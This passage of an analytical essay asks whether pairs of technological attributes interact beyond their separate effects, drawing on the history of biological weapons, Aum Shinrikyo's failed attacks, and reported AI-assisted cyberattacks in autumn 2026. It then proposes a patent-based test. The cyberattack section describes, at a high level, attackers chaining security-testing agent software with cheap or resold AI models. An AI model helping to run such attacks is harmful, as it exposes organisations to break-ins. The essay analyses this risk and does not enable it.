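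Governments agreed in 1925 not to use biological weapons in war, but several continued to develop them. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing and stockpiling them. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large programme, which included smallpox and plague.

Deliberate use of weapons that are both deadly and contagious has caused almost no deaths per year since 1945. This record doesn't show whether deadliness and contagion interact weakly, or even partly cancel, or whether contagion makes an attack far more deadly but also makes governments far less willing to attack, because an epidemic can return to the country that started it.

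Natural diseases help separate these explanations, because nobody decides whether to use them. Colds spread easily but kill few people. Rabies is almost always fatal but rarely spreads between people, and it kills tens of thousands a year. Smallpox was both deadly and contagious. It killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, an average of several million a year until vaccination ended it, which is far more than colds and rabies combined. Once a disease is circulating, deadliness and contagion strongly reinforce each other.

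Governments probably held back from using contagious weapons partly because of the danger to the user. That can't be the only reason, because they have hardly used anthrax either, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. Treaties, moral revulsion and doubts about military value apply to both kinds of weapon. The danger may have helped to prevent the use of contagious weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from producing them.

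Lack of skill has also protected the world. *AI and Cheap Weapons* describes the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money and tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin. Both attempts failed because its members did not understand what they were working with. Neither agent is contagious, so the failures are no evidence about the combination, but they show that a low death toll is not always due to restraint.

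The reason for the low number matters because restraint depends on who holds the weapon. *AI and Cheap Weapons* says that one hypothetical engineered organism would be so destructive that most actors would have no practical use for it, but that a doomsday cult might still want it.

The resemblance to AI is also weaker than it first appears. A germ spreads among its victims, which raises the number of deaths from each use, while a computer program is easy to copy among its owners, which raises the number of people who could use it. Contagious weapons are therefore little evidence of what would happen if millions of people owned something very destructive. It is impossible to tell whether the combination exceeded the additive sum for yearly deaths from deliberate use, because all the numbers since 1945 are close to zero and nobody has made a weapon from a mild contagious disease such as a cold.

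### AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers were combining software that directs AI models through the steps of an attack with cheap, capable AI models. Security testers had developed the software to check their clients' defences. The models were either open ones or closed ones to which criminals had resold access.

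The agency emphasised how familiar the attacks were. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and their AI agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than a person would, and they cost little to run in large numbers. Standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This fits an earlier forecast by the NCSC that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

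On this description, the autumn's attacks could still reflect an interaction, even though they may all have exploited old weaknesses, because an interaction can change the number of attacks without producing a new kind. Suppose hackers with ordinary tools carry out 100 attacks a month. Attack software with costly models raises this to 120, and cheap models without the software raise it to 150, so adding the two increases to the original 100 gives 170. If hackers with both the software and cheap models carry out 170 attacks, the number has risen markedly without any interaction. If they carry out 400, the interaction accounts for 230 of them.

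There is a plausible reason to expect the larger number. Attack software that runs on an expensive model costs too much to aim at thousands of organisations, and a cheap model without the software needs a skilled person to direct it. Only an attacker with both the software and a cheap model can get by with little money and little skill. Checking this would take counts of attacks for all four combinations (a cheap or expensive model, with or without the software), and the NCSC's announcement, as Martin reports it, contains none.

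The record is also very short. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November officials pointed to a surge in the discovery of software flaws but said experts had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported a rise that had begun in September. Reports evidently arrive late, and some of the increase could come from defenders noticing more attacks, since the automated ones are "noisy", meaning easy to detect.

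The noisiness of automated attacks could also make the answer depend on which outcome is measured. If defenders catch most of these attacks early, the two attributes could greatly increase the number of attacks but have much less effect on the damage. The NCSC warns, however, that future attack software may be stealthier.

The models' capability also matters. A week after its announcement, the agency warned in another post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in the leading models was changing the risks for every organisation. The autumn attacks mostly combined cheap copying with modest destructive power. An interaction between these attributes that is hard to see at that level could be large once attackers have much more capable models. For now, nobody can tell whether the number of attacks exceeded the sum of the attributes'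 separate effects.

### Remembered and forgotten combinations

Thermonuclear missiles and ransomware probably had greater effects than the sum of their separate attributes, and the records for contagious weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks are inadequate. These cases don't show that half or more of all combinations produce large interactions, because people are more likely to remember the combinations that do. People remember thermonuclear missiles because the combination changed world politics. Historians have little reason to study a clock radio, which is about as useful as a separate clock and radio.

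Selective memory can severely distort the apparent rate of large interactions. Suppose that inventors join attributes in 1,000 technologies, and that 100 of these greatly exceed the sum of the attributes' separate effects. If people remember half of those 100 and only 1% of the other 900, then 50 of the 59 combinations they remember will have large interactions. A historian working from memory would put the rate at about 85%, when it is actually 10%.

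Selection can also hide interactions between attributes. Inventors tend to abandon combinations that turn out worse than the sum of their parts, such as the flying car, which has to be light enough to fly and sturdy enough for traffic. Governments may avoid combinations that would be too dangerous, as they perhaps did with contagious weapons, so the most harmful interactions may not appear in death tolls. People therefore remember surprisingly successful combinations more than those that were disappointing or too frightening to use.

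Another problem is that historians choose the attributes after they know the result. Atlas combined a ballistic missile with a thermonuclear warhead, a blunt nose, better engines and a new management organisation. Someone who wants an example of a strong interaction can pick the pair that best illustrates one, and can also choose which outcome to measure. In the missile case, the interaction is large when measured by the chance of destroying a city, but zero when measured by deaths since 1945.

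The critics may still be right about destructive power and cheap copying. "Easy nukes" is a claim about that one combination, which would be worrying even if most other combinations were additive. But famous examples can't establish whether large interactions are more or less common among technologies than in factorial experiments.

### How a fair test would work

A fair test would choose its cases by a rule that doesn't depend on how they turned out. Patents are one possible source, because patent offices keep records of forgotten inventions as well as famous ones and assign each invention to technical classes. An investigator could draw 100 patents at random from all those in a given period that joined two classes for the first time.

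For each invention that belongs to both classes, the investigator would need three others for comparison, one from each class alone and one from neither as a baseline. The investigator should write a rule for choosing them, such as taking the closest in date that served the same purpose. Assistants who don't know how any of the inventions fared could then apply the rule, so they couldn't favour comparisons that produce an interaction.

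The investigator would also choose the outcome and its scale in advance, because interactions can appear or vanish depending on that choice. The number of users ten years after launch would be a reasonable outcome, since adoption is easier to measure than harm. The plan should state how far a result must be from the additive sum to count as a large interaction, and the investigator should publish the plan before collecting any outcome data.

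Some of the gap between a result and the additive sum will always come from other differences between the inventions. To measure how much, the investigator could compare pairs of inventions that have the same attributes. If ordinary radios from the same year often differ threefold in number of users, a threefold gap between a clock radio's number of users and the additive sum is not evidence of an interaction.

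Some of the 300 comparison inventions would have no usable record. The investigator should report how many combinations had gaps instead of dropping them, because the missing ones may differ from the rest. An invention that had both attributes but was never sold also belongs in the results, with zero users.

A hundred complete cases would give a useful but imprecise estimate of how often large interactions occur. If 33 of them had large interactions, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 25% to 43%. With 10 out of 30, it would run from about 19% to 51%, which would do little to resolve the dispute.

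A random sample of patents would contain few weapons and probably nothing as destructive as a nuclear bomb. It would give a base rate for ordinary technologies, and a critic could reasonably object that extreme attributes interact more. A second test could sample from all the weapons that one country's armed forces developed over several decades, including cancelled projects, and use performance in trials as the outcome. This would include more destructive technologies and avoid waiting for wars, but it would miss the effects of deterrence and of who ends up owning the weapon.

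Nobody appears to have run either test. The closest work is Li, Sudarsanam and Frey's collection of factorial experiments, but nobody has counted interactions the same way across whole technologies.
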